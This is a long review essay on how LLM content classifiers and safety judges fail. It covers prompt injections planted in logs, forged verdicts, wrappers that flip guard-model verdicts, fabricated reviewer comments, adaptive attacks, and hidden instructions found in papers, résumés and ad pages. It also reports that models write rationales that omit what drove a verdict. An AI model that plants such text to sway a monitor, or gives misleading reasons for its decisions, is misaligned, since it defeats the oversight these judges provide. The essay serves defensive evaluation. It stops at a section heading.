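Some companies now ask a language model which entries in their server traffic logs show an attack. The attacker writes part of any entry that records an attack, because the log stores the web address, username or browser name that the attacker sent. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) put injections into those fields in synthetic logs and asked GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, to label each entry. Each condition had 120 malicious entries.

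In Pandey and Bhujang's test, a classifier with no defences in its prompt labelled 68% of malicious entries benign when the injected text claimed to be from a security administrator who had cleared the entry. The rate was 17% for fake closing tags followed by a forged verdict, and zero for direct commands to ignore previous instructions. Before the test, Pandey and Bhujang had built a simulated analyst from the older literature on prompt injection, and it predicted that those direct commands would succeed 92% of the time. Attack success rates evidently go out of date, and the rates from this study may have too.

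The fake closing tags were much more effective when the model wrote a summary instead of a label. In 96% of the summaries, the model left out the attack, played it down or repeated the forged verdict. It almost never wrote the word "benign", so software that searched the summaries for that label would have missed nearly all of these failures. A moderator who reads an LLM judge's rationale may be misled in the same way, although the study did not include a test of this.

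### Wrapping an unchanged reply

Zhou and colleagues tested eight judges with nine wrappers, which are fixed texts added around a chatbot's reply. Half of the 600 replies were harmful and half were refusals. Putting a short refusal before an unchanged harmful reply turned 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts (19.9%) into "safe". The same wrapper changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. A different wrapper, a preface saying the reply was for a university course, made Llama Guard 4 pass 12.3% of the harmful replies it had otherwise caught, and nearly all of those passed again on every repeat. No wrapper changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts of OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

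Wrappers that only changed the tone, such as a disclaimer or moral reflection, changed about 2% of verdicts by GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4. Wrappers that added a claim changed 5% to 6%. For both models, the strongest wrapper never changed a verdict on replies about malware or hacking, and it changed verdicts most often on prose topics such as disinformation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code.

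*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports much higher rates for three small open models used as judges. At least one of four wrappers overturned between 57% and 100% of their correct "unsafe" verdicts, compared with 3.4% for a classifier trained for the job. The 100% figure is rough because that model had caught only 16 harmful replies. Training a model for the job doesn't guarantee resistance either, since one sentence was enough to change Llama Guard 3's verdicts.

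### Arguing with the first verdict

Some moderation systems let a person comment on the model's verdict and then ask the model to decide again. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the comment is wrong. Each model first labelled a post as hateful or normal. It then received the post, its own verdict and a fabricated comment that was styled as feedback from a human annotator and argued for the opposite label.

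The simplest comment just contradicted the verdict. Others changed the boundary between hateful and normal, gave a made-up interpretation of the post being classified, or did both. GPT-5.1 wrote these interpretations and people checked them. The table shows accuracy on one of the two collections of social media posts.

| Model | First verdict | After a bare contradiction | After the most damaging comment |
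|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 85% | 65% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 52% | 22% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78% | 74% | 45% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5 were almost equally accurate without injected text, but Gemini-2.5 lost about twice as much accuracy when it was added. A platform that compared only their initial accuracy would have missed this difference.

It was generally easier to get a harmless post labeled hateful than a hateful post labeled harmless. On the second collection, the comment that combined both methods cut accuracy on harmless posts by an average of 70% of its starting value, and accuracy on hateful posts by 23%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite tendency.

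The result is relevant to appeals, although the study tested comments presented as a reviewer's feedback, not appeals from users. Someone appealing a removal would argue that a hateful post is harmless. Most of these models were harder to sway in that direction, but they still changed their verdicts often. GPT-5.1's accuracy on hateful posts in the first collection fell from 78% to 56%. Someone who reports a rival's harmless post and argues that it contains coded abuse would be pushing most models in the direction they were easier to sway. Both effects would be smaller if the model gives a user's argument less weight than a reviewer's.

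After one misleading comment lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy, a neutral request to reconsider lowered it further. A second misleading comment of a different kind also lowered it further.

An appeal system needs a model that can tell a good argument from a bad one, which is much harder to test than whether it resists bad arguments. Every comment in these attacks was wrong, so a model that ignored all feedback would get a perfect score, but it would also reject every justified appeal.

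### Why the rates differ

The same version of Jev appears in three of these studies, with attack success rates from 0% to 92%. Differences in the attackers' resources account for much of this range.

| Study and task | What the attacker could do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, moderation | Add a fixed command or excuse | 0–1% |
| Li and colleagues, moderation, 50 closest cases | Combine nine prepared phrases, up to 8 queries | 10% |
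| Wu and Lim, tool choice | Add a fixed instruction | 1.8% |
| Wu and Lim, tool choice | Search 72 combinations, 24 further queries | 3.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, mixed questions | Have a language model write new commands, up to 96 queries | 92% |

The 92% comes from an adaptive attack. A language model proposed 24 edits at a time, was given how far each had moved Jev's answer, and used these results to write the next batch. Plausible but invalid arguments, written the same way, overturned 77% of Jev's correct decisions. Synonyms, paraphrases and reordered options overturned at most 9%. The average across all twelve methods was 46%.

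To measure how much the search contributed, Hu and colleagues tested 465 pairs of a question and a method. The first proposal alone succeeded in 13% of them, and the full search in 43%. The search had a large effect, but it leaves much of the gap with Wu and Lim unexplained. Wu and Lim's program could only rearrange prepared phrases, while Hu and colleagues' language model could write about the particular question. The two studies also used different questions, and many of Hu and colleagues' may have been closer to borderline.

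Commands to ignore the instructions show how misleading a single rate can be. They failed on GPT-4o-mini and weakened the attack in Wu and Lim's study, but commands of the same general type produced the 92% result after a language model tailored them to each question. Stock phrases are a poor test of a classifier because its makers probably know those attacks best.

Attackers can succeed without seeing the model's probabilities. When Li and colleagues showed the attacker only the final action, the search against Jev succeeded on 4 of 50 requests, compared with 5 when they showed the probabilities. Against GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded on 14, compared with 11. The full search against Jev took about 200 seconds and cost $0.05. An attacker may not need to query the target. Hu and colleagues sent the edits they had found against Jev unchanged to eight open typed decision models, where they overturned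 34% to 52% of correct decisions.

The measured success rate also depends on how success is defined. In Li and colleagues' moderation test, the request for a general explanation led Jev to treat 19 of 79 flagged requests (24%) more leniently, but only 7 (9%) passed outright. Counting an item as a success if any of several attacks works also raises the rate. For Phi-3.5-mini, one of the small judges in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, single wrappers succeeded on 18% to 41% of the replies it had caught, and at least one of the four succeeded on 57%. The 57% figure is appropriate when an attacker can resubmit, and the single-wrapper figures when the attacker has only one try.

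All of these rates leave out the items that a system gets wrong without any attack, but a platform cares about total errors. Under the two forged verdicts, Jev and GPT-6 Astra would each still catch about 44 of the 100 phishing emails. The GLM judges would catch around 70, partly because they caught more without an attack.

### Attempts in real submissions

Researchers created all the attacks described so far. People have also planted instructions in real submissions, but finding an attempt is much easier than showing that it worked.

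The best-known attempts are in research papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints, with lead authors from 14 institutions, contained instructions for AI reviewers to be positive, hidden in white or very small text. One professor defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to a model. The same month, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared that hiding a prompt to get a favourable review is scientific misconduct. Nikkei Asia's findings do not show that any of the instructions improved a review.

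ICML later provided better evidence that models in real use follow text hidden in papers. For its 2026 conference, the organisers hid their own instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, telling any model that read the file to use certain phrases. The phrases turned up in reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models, and ICML rejected nearly 500 papers connected to those reviewers. ICML did not measure whether hidden text could change a recommendation, which would be a larger effect than adding a phrase.

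Hidden text in job applications seems to be fairly common. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that about 1% of résumés contained such a trick, and that the staffing firm ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year. These figures cover attempts the companies caught and don't measure how many applicants got an interview because of hidden text.

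In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a web page for a fraudulent offer that contained hidden instructions for an AI ad-review system to approve the page. Unit 42 presented it as the first such case seen outside a laboratory. The page shows that someone tried the attack, but not whether any advertising platform's system approved the page as a result.

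Hu and colleagues came closest to demonstrating a successful injection against a classifier in a working product. They set up Agentgateway, software that screens traffic to AI models, with its official Jev check. Agentgateway rejected a jailbreak request but allowed the same request after they inserted an argument into it.

Counts of real attempts probably understate how many succeed, because a submission that gets past the classifier looks like any other approval and nobody has a reason to inspect it. A platform could measure the effect by searching its accepted submissions for hidden text, removing that text and running the classifier again. Any verdict that changed by more than the model's usual variation between runs would count as a successful injection.

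## Confident hallucination: wrong verdicts and invented reasons without an attacker

Language-model classifiers make many mistakes on ordinary text. Jev passed 21 of 100 harmful requests and flagged 27 of 100 harmless ones, though nobody had tampered with them. High-confidence mistakes are the most troublesome because the surrounding software then acts without human review.

Hallucination usually refers to false statements by chatbots. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe such answers as overconfident, plausible falsehoods.

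For a classifier, confident hallucination is best defined as a wrong verdict, or an invented fact or rule supporting a verdict, given with high confidence. Confidence is high when the probability the model assigns to its verdict is past the threshold at which software acts without review, or when a written reply contains no hedging.

People use the word for four different failures. Suppose the forum bans the sale of working firearms, and an LLM judge blocks the post about the grandfather's pistol with the plugged barrel:

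| Failure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The judge gives a violation a probability of 0.97, although the pistol cannot fire | Compare the label with the policy and the post |
| Invented fact | The rationale mentions ammunition, which the post does not offer | Search the post |
| Invented rule | The rationale cites a ban on military items, which the policy does not contain | Search the policy |
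| Unfaithful rationale | The rationale blames the asking price, but the judge returns the same verdict without the price | Change the post and run the judge again |

These failures can occur separately. A judge may invent the ammunition and still be right to block a post because it breaks some other rule. An unfaithful rationale may contain nothing false about the post or the policy, so a moderator who checks every sentence will find no mistake. Strictly, such a rationale fits the definition only if it comes with a wrong verdict or an invention.

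A typed decision model doesn't output a rationale, but it can still apply a rule that the developer never wrote. Laya and Open-Jev, the two models in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026), did this when they followed an option's name instead of its definition.

### Wrong verdicts and contested ones

Moderation policies often leave room for argument, and a verdict can't be wrong if there is no right one. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) had people and models choose between two offensive posts. When both posts used the same slur, the models made the same choice as the person in 49% to 60% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the slurs were furthest apart in offensiveness, agreement was 84% to 97%. Only one person judged each pair, so the study did not measure how often people would have disagreed with each other. Still, it would be odd to call the models'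 choices on the same-slur pairs hallucinations.

Most of the models were also sensitive to which post came first, even on the easy pairs. Reasonable disagreement does not explain that.

One way to separate errors from contested cases is to have several informed people independently judge the post under the policy. If nearly all of them agree, the opposite verdict is an error. If they split, neither verdict is an error, but a probability of 0.97 for either one is too high.

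Whether a reclaimed slur should be removed depends heavily on the policy. A slur can be abusive when a stranger uses it but affectionate between friends who belong to the group it targets. One policy in *Alignment Inertia* (2026) removes only posts that explicitly dehumanize people for a characteristic such as race, while another removes any slur regardless of intent. Removing an affectionate use is an error under the first policy but correct under the second, even if the people the slur targets dislike the result. A judge applying the first policy invents a rule if it writes that the policy bans all slurs.

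A quotation that condemns hate is usually a clearer case. Suppose a woman posts an abusive message she received and adds that nobody should have to read such things. Few careful readers would flag her post under a policy against promoting hate, so a confident "hate" label is wrong. If the rationale includes a claim that she threatened someone, the judge has attributed the quoted words to her and invented a fact about the submission.

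Sarcasm is often hard to judge without the surrounding conversation. "Wonderful, another one of them on our street" could be bigotry or mockery of a bigoted neighbour. Informed readers would probably split on the sentence alone, so high confidence in either verdict is unjustified. If the previous comment makes the joke obvious, the label "hateful" is wrong. That error harms the person who wrote the sentence whether or not the platform sent the previous comment to the model, but only the platform can supply a missing comment.

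The remaining case is a true claim about an event that happened after the model's training data ends. Suppose a post correctly reports that a minister resigned yesterday, but the training data ends while she was still in office. Labeling the post false with a probability of 0.97 is a confident hallucination, even though the label agrees with the training data. Without access to newer information, the model should return "cannot determine".

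Kalai and colleagues would call the error about the minister extrinsic, because it contradicts external reality. An intrinsic hallucination, like the invented ammunition, contradicts the prompt itself. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. A search for recent news could correct the label on the minister's resignation, but it would not help a model that misreads its prompt.

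### Why models guess

A forced choice between labels is the simplest cause of confident wrong verdicts. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores, so at T = 1, scores of 12 and 9 for "hateful" and "not hateful" give 0.95 and 0.05, as do scores of 2 and −1. If neither label fits the post well, the model can still return 0.95 for the one that fits slightly better. Developers can add another option, such as "Hard to say" in the toxicity prompt from *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), but it only helps if the model chooses it for the right posts.

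Missing context is another cause. The main prompt in the same study shows the model a comment alone, while another version also includes the comment it replies to. A human moderator who saw only the reply could open the thread. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) point out in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that models judge dilemmas as presented and cannot ask about what is missing. A developer can build a system that fetches more material, but someone has to decide in advance what it will look up. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026), for example, uses web search to help a model classify newly coined Chinese terms.

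Kalai and colleagues trace further errors to training. Models first learn the distribution of a huge body of text, and some facts in it, such as birthdays, follow no pattern the model could use to infer them. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already linked hallucination to such facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage.

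The 2025 paper generalises the result by comparing two tasks: producing a valid statement, and telling valid statements from invalid ones. In its simplest form the bound is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are errors, err_iiv is its error rate when used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and invalid statements, and δ measures miscalibration. A birthday question has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. A model that missorts 10% of such statements will therefore produce errors at least about 20% of the time if δ is small.

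This bound is not much use for moderation. A yes/no question has one right answer and one wrong one, so the ratio is 1, and since err_iiv is at most about one half, the right-hand side is never much above zero. Kalai and colleagues cover such questions with separate theorems, but their argument about grading is more relevant here.

Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p scores p points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer loses k points, the average score from guessing is p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above k / (1 + k). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because they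 think a few extra hallucination tests cannot outweigh hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

This account of the incentive seems right, and a moderation benchmark that scores only "safe" and "unsafe" creates the same one. But the account does not establish how many of a given model's errors the incentive causes. Better scoring also would not supply a missing comment or make the model better at reading sarcasm. And when a model abstains, a person has to review the post, so a model that abstained on every difficult post would make few confident errors but leave most of the hard work to people.

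### One post, several verdicts

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran the same content through seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier. They concluded that the choice of system fundamentally determines what counts as hate speech. Even two general-purpose models can differ widely. In *"Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome"* (2026), a study of communities around romance games, DeepSeek-V3 detected 80% of the toxic posts in one set, while GPT-4o detected 40%. More than 80% of each model's flags were correct, so a moderator who looked only at flagged posts would hardly notice that GPT-4o had missed more.

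If a post has one right label and two models disagree, one of them must be wrong. Two models that disagree on 20% of such posts therefore have an average error rate of at least 10%. The calculation doesn't work for contested posts, which probably account for a good share of real disagreements. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the models usually chose the same label. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 agreed least on posts from the moderated set, scoring 0.78 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the researchers then read the disagreements, and the model whose decisions they preferred varied with the type of disagreement.

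Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because they can make the same mistakes. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) tested ten models on replies to crowdsourced fact-checks. When a toxic reply supported the fact-check, the models caught it only 36.4% of the time on average. That average covers only 67 replies and includes two older systems that caught almost none. The likely explanation is that the models give too much weight to a reply's endorsement of an accurate fact-check, even when the reply also abuses someone.

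A single model can also change its verdict when someone rewords the policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this on judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent behaved safely. The rewrites rearranged sentences, swapped "must not" for "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators certified that each rewrite kept the policy's meaning.

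Since judges change some verdicts even on identical requests, Weng and colleagues subtracted that rate:

excess flip rate = P(flip after rewrite) − P(flip on identical rerun).

The excess flip rate is the percentage of verdicts that change after a rewrite minus the percentage that change on a rerun. The four small judges in the main test had excess rates of up to 9.1 percentage points, and moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of them. Between 18% and 43% of the observed flips were on clear cases under rewrites that preserved the meaning. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no excess flips.

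The judges did respond to real changes. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. Weng and colleagues describe the responses to real and cosmetic changes as comparable in strength, which seems too harsh given these figures. Still, a 9-point excess would be a serious problem for someone whose account depends on the verdict.

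Smaller and older models can be much less stable. *Safety-Flag* (2026) asked models to answer with a letter, then replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag". On a set of ethics questions, this change cut Gemma-2-9B's false-alarm rate from 26% to 4% but raised the share of harmful items it missed from 6% to 46%. On another benchmark, rewording the instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate from 97% to 49%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose only from 21% to 24%.

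There is no obvious way to find the best wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared judge prompts that people had rated as largely equivalent (76 out of 100 on average) and found low agreement between their verdicts. No style of wording consistently improved agreement. Adding detail doesn't reliably help either. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) gave typed decision models a definition of hate speech, which changed up to 28% of their predictions without consistently improving them. Splitting the definition into several questions significantly improved performance in only 20% of comparisons.

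An assigned personality can have an even larger effect. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B judged the same items under different political personas. At least two personas disagreed on 663 items (96%) in one dataset and on 42% of items in another. These figures rise with the number of personas, so they overstate how often a given pair disagrees. The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) describes similar tests on six models, in which personas shifted judgments in line with their ideology without much change in overall accuracy.

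### Errors that fall on particular groups

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) is an audit that uses reclaimed slurs because the same word can have opposite meanings. It tested four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and Perspective API on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the relevant community.

Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur reclaimed in Black communities, nearly every system scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only with definitions added to the prompt.

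WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every post containing a reclaimed slur as harmful. This result is partly an artefact, because WildGuard's developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang counted its "harmful request" label as "derogatory". The result for Llama Guard 3 is more informative because the model was wrong by its own policy. It flagged many of these posts as hate, but its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people, which a friendly use of a reclaimed slur does not do.

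Missing context probably explains some of these errors. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, but WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 did not have that information. A platform may not have it either, and asking users to prove their race or sexuality would create a different problem.

Definitions improved the performance of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened that of Llama 3 and WildChat. Chance and Chang also told ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. Its average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on reclaimed posts and by 0.06 on derogatory ones. Chance and Chang interpret this as a general drop, not a better understanding of the posts. But the drop was about twice as large on reclaimed posts, so the model may have distinguished between the two to some extent.

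Chance and Chang note that earlier hate speech classifiers also tended to treat markers of African American English as signs of toxicity. The audit does not test dialect separately from slurs, so it cannot show how much of that problem remains in newer models.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Perspective API and the best open classifier for each language on tweets. It found that in every language, full automation would either remove large amounts of harmless content or miss a substantial share of the hate speech. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the best trained classifiers scored as most hateful, an average of 38% were merely offensive, with profanity or aggression but no attack on a protected group. This finding comes from trained classifiers, not prompted models, but it is still a reason to be cautious about high scores.

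### Reasons written after the fact

When an LLM judge's reply begins with UNSAFE, the model has computed the probability of that word before writing any of the rationale. It then writes a rationale that fits both the post and that verdict. The rationale may mention the features that affected the verdict, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that a rationale can be plausible to a reader without identifying the source of the decision.

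If a model writes its reasons before its verdict, the reasons can influence the verdict, but they may still leave out what mattered. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) and *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) both cite experiments by Turpin and others in which models wrote out their reasoning before answering questions from a test of social bias. When a stereotype had driven the answer, the reasoning often defended the answer without mentioning the stereotype. Later work by Chen and others found that newer reasoning models also rarely mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

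In the *Explanation Fairness* study, models receive a fixed decision and only have to justify it. A model can evidently write reasons for a decision it did not make, so a moderator can learn little from a fluent rationale about where the verdict came from.

Testing faithfulness requires changing the input. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures which concepts in a question most affect the answer, compares them with the concepts in the model's explanation, and found several kinds of unfaithful explanation in three models. For the pistol post, a developer could remove the price, the plugged barrel and the word "pistol" one at a time. If only removing "pistol" changes the verdict, but the rationale cites the price, the rationale is unfaithful.

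These experiments used question answering, so the rate for moderation is uncertain. The closest evidence comes from Chance and Chang, who compared the wording of moderation rationales. Rationales from different models were highly similar even when the models chose different labels, although the similarity measure tends to score any two texts on the same subject highly. When the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use, the models repeated the definitions' vocabulary whichever label they chose. For one slur, "reclamatory" became the most distinctive word in the rationales for *derogatory* verdicts. A rationale that uses a definition's words therefore doesn't show that the model applied the definition.

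*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) used simple, transparent text classifiers to pick out the evidence in each text, then compared this evidence with the language model's explanation. Explanations for correct predictions differed systematically from those for wrong ones. This difference might help a platform find suspicious verdicts, but because the evidence comes from a separate classifier, a good match does not prove that the explanation reflects how the model reached its verdict.

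### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans, was looking for contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a program that used language models to label contracts the VA could cancel as "munchable". He had no background in health care or government. He told ProPublica that he finished the first version on his second day on the job.

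The program gave the model only the first 2,500 words of each contract, according to the AI Incident Database. Those pages give a sparse summary and rarely contain the full terms. The model's instructions, parts of which the Orlando Advocate reprinted from ProPublica, told it to "always" give a comprehensive description of who the contract was with, what it provided and who benefited. They also told it that medical records systems and health care IT "directly supporting patient care" were not munchable. The model had no information about which services a hospital needs or the law requires.

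The clearest errors were in the contract values. The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, but some were worth as little as $35,000, according to ProPublica's investigation, republished by Truthout. The largest overestimates were therefore nearly a thousandfold.

ProPublica called this hallucination but also described the model as misreading the contracts, and the AI Incident Database reports that the model confused different sums of money within the same contract. The model either took a real $34 million figure from elsewhere in a contract and attached it to the wrong thing, or made the number up. Either way, it returned a false fact about the submission. The same value appeared more than a thousand times, probably because of a common cause, such as a standard clause in the contracts or something in the program. A simple comparison with the better figures in public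 databases would have exposed the error.

The model also marked a contract for internet service as munchable. ProPublica blamed unclear and conflicting instructions, since Lavingia had told the model to mark anything that was not "directly supporting patient care". A hospital needs the internet, but it is debatable whether the connection directly supports patient care. On a literal reading, the model applied a bad rule correctly, so the label was a harmful mistake by the program as a whole but a doubtful example of confident hallucination.

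This case had several of the causes described above. The model was given only the first 2,500 words of each contract, which left out most of the text, and the instruction to always write a comprehensive description left little room to report that the answer was missing. Lavingia also used outdated, inexpensive models. A newer model might have read the sums correctly, but it would still have lacked the rest of the contract.

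The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The VA's press secretary said employees review contracts several times before the department cancels or reduces any. Democratic members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs later counted 655 cancelled contracts. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the cancellations included gene sequencing devices for developing cancer treatments. Two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate. Lawmakers told ProPublica and others at a public forum that the VA's own lists of cancelled contracts were incomplete and inaccurate, which makes it difficult to trace a particular cancellation to a wrong value or label.

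## What a confidence score can and cannot catch

The usual precaution against wrong verdicts is to let software act when the model is confident and send the remaining cases to a person. TypeSafe's recipe does this, with a review band between 0.35 and 0.70. The precaution helps only if confidence tends to be low when a verdict is wrong. This holds reasonably well for some classifiers on ordinary text, but results on text written to change the verdict range from complete success to almost complete failure.

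### Computed and stated confidence

Researchers use "token confidence" for a score computed from token probabilities, and "stated" or "verbalized confidence" for a number that the model writes. The two can differ. A judge might give the token for "unsafe" a probability of 0.99 and then write that its confidence is 70%.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared the two on identical answers. Five small open models answered short factual questions from four datasets and wrote down how likely each answer was to be right. For an answer of L tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_L, the token score was the geometric mean:

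c = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_L)^(1/L).

A label made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets a score of 0.6. If a label is a single token, its score is that token's probability.

Kim and Kang then kept each answer fixed and changed the text before it. The token scores averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answers. Their AUROC, the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, also rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The stated numbers had an AUROC of 0.70, so whether they beat the token scores depended on which prompt a researcher used.

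Most of this shift came from changing the instruction, so a threshold that suits one prompt may not suit another. A forum that rewords its firearms policy should probably set its thresholds again. The effect may be smaller for classifiers, because the models in this study wrote free text. When they chose a letter from a list of options, the AUROC comparison moved by only 0.04 on average and the same measure remained better, although one model's calibration still shifted a lot.

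Kim and Kang gave models ready-made answers and asked them only to state the probability that each was correct. On average, the models rated a correct answer just 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs they rated the wrong answer higher. Switching a correct answer to the dataset's preferred spelling raised its rating by 0.114. A developer does something similar when asking one model how sure it is of another model's verdict. Large commercial judges may rate answers more accurately than the small models in the study.

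### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its verdicts that are right. Write ŷ for the verdict, y for the correct label and p̂ for the confidence. Perfect calibration means that

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p

for every value of p.

Nobody can check this for every possible value, so researchers sort verdicts into bins of similar confidence, often ten of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

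ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Here N is the total number of verdicts, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of those verdicts that are right, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence.

Suppose a model returns 1,000 verdicts at 0.98 confidence and 880 are right. They all fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.88 − 0.98| = 0.10. A platform that took the 0.98 literally would expect 20 wrong verdicts and get 120.

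Now suppose the model returns another 1,000 verdicts at 0.60, of which 600 are right. The gap in the new bin is zero, so the ECE for all 2,000 verdicts is 0.05, half what it was before. But the confident verdicts, which the software acts on without review, are as unreliable as they were.

Calibration errors can also cancel out within a bin. If a model gives 1,000 verdicts a confidence of 0.88 and 880 are right, the ECE is zero. But if 100 of the posts are by speakers of a minority dialect and only 70 of those verdicts are right, the model is wrong about 30% of their posts and 10% of everyone else's. A platform would have to measure calibration separately for each group to notice this.

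Even perfect calibration doesn't prevent confident errors. Among verdicts with a calibrated score of 0.98, about one in 50 is wrong, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. A platform that makes a million such decisions makes about 20,000 mistakes.

### Correcting overconfidence in guard models

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, was the first large study of calibration in guard models. It is now mostly of historical interest because it covers models from 2023 and 2024. It tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. WildGuard, the best at classifying users' prompts, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4%, and the original Llama Guard had 28.5%. Several models gave most of their verdicts a confidence between 90% and 100%, far more often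 than their accuracy justified.

Calibration also depended heavily on which chatbot wrote the text. On replies to jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard 2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.8% when the chatbot was Qwen and 39.4% when it was Zephyr. A developer who checks calibration on one chatbot's output can't assume it will hold for another's.

Liu and colleagues tried to correct the scores without retraining the models. Temperature scaling adjusts the temperature T in the softmax formula. The developer picks the T that makes the correct labels most probable on a set of labelled examples:

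T* = argmin_T −Σ_i log p_T(y_i | x_i).

In the example of the 1,000 verdicts, a T of about 1.95 would turn 0.98 into 0.88 and close the gap.

With two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change which label is more probable for each post or how the posts rank by confidence. It can therefore correct a platform's estimate of how many errors to expect at a given score, but it can't identify which verdicts are wrong.

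Contextual calibration addresses a different problem, a model's leaning towards one label before it has read anything. The developer sends an input with no content, such as a single space, and divides the model's later probabilities by the ones it returned for the blank:

p̂(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) / p(y | blank).

Llama Guard 3 gave a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe. Suppose it then gives a post 0.80 for safe and 0.20 for unsafe. Dividing these by the blank-prompt probabilities, 0.905 and 0.095, gives 0.88 and 2.11, which rescale to 0.30 for safe and 0.70 for unsafe. This correction needs no labelled examples and, unlike temperature scaling, can reverse a verdict.

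These are the average ECEs for prompts, before and after each correction:

| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |

The improvements are small, and contextual calibration made WildGuard much worse. Temperature scaling may have done so little partly because Liu and colleagues chose T on a single benchmark and used it on all the others. A platform that chose T using labelled examples of its own traffic would probably do better.

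Neither method addresses one cause of some of the miscalibration, which is that the score for a chatbot's reply can depend largely on the user's prompt. Liu and colleagues asked the Llama Guard models to judge a reply that they had replaced with a single space. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank reply a 63% probability of being safe when the prompt was safe, and 16% when the prompt was unsafe.

### Jev's probabilities

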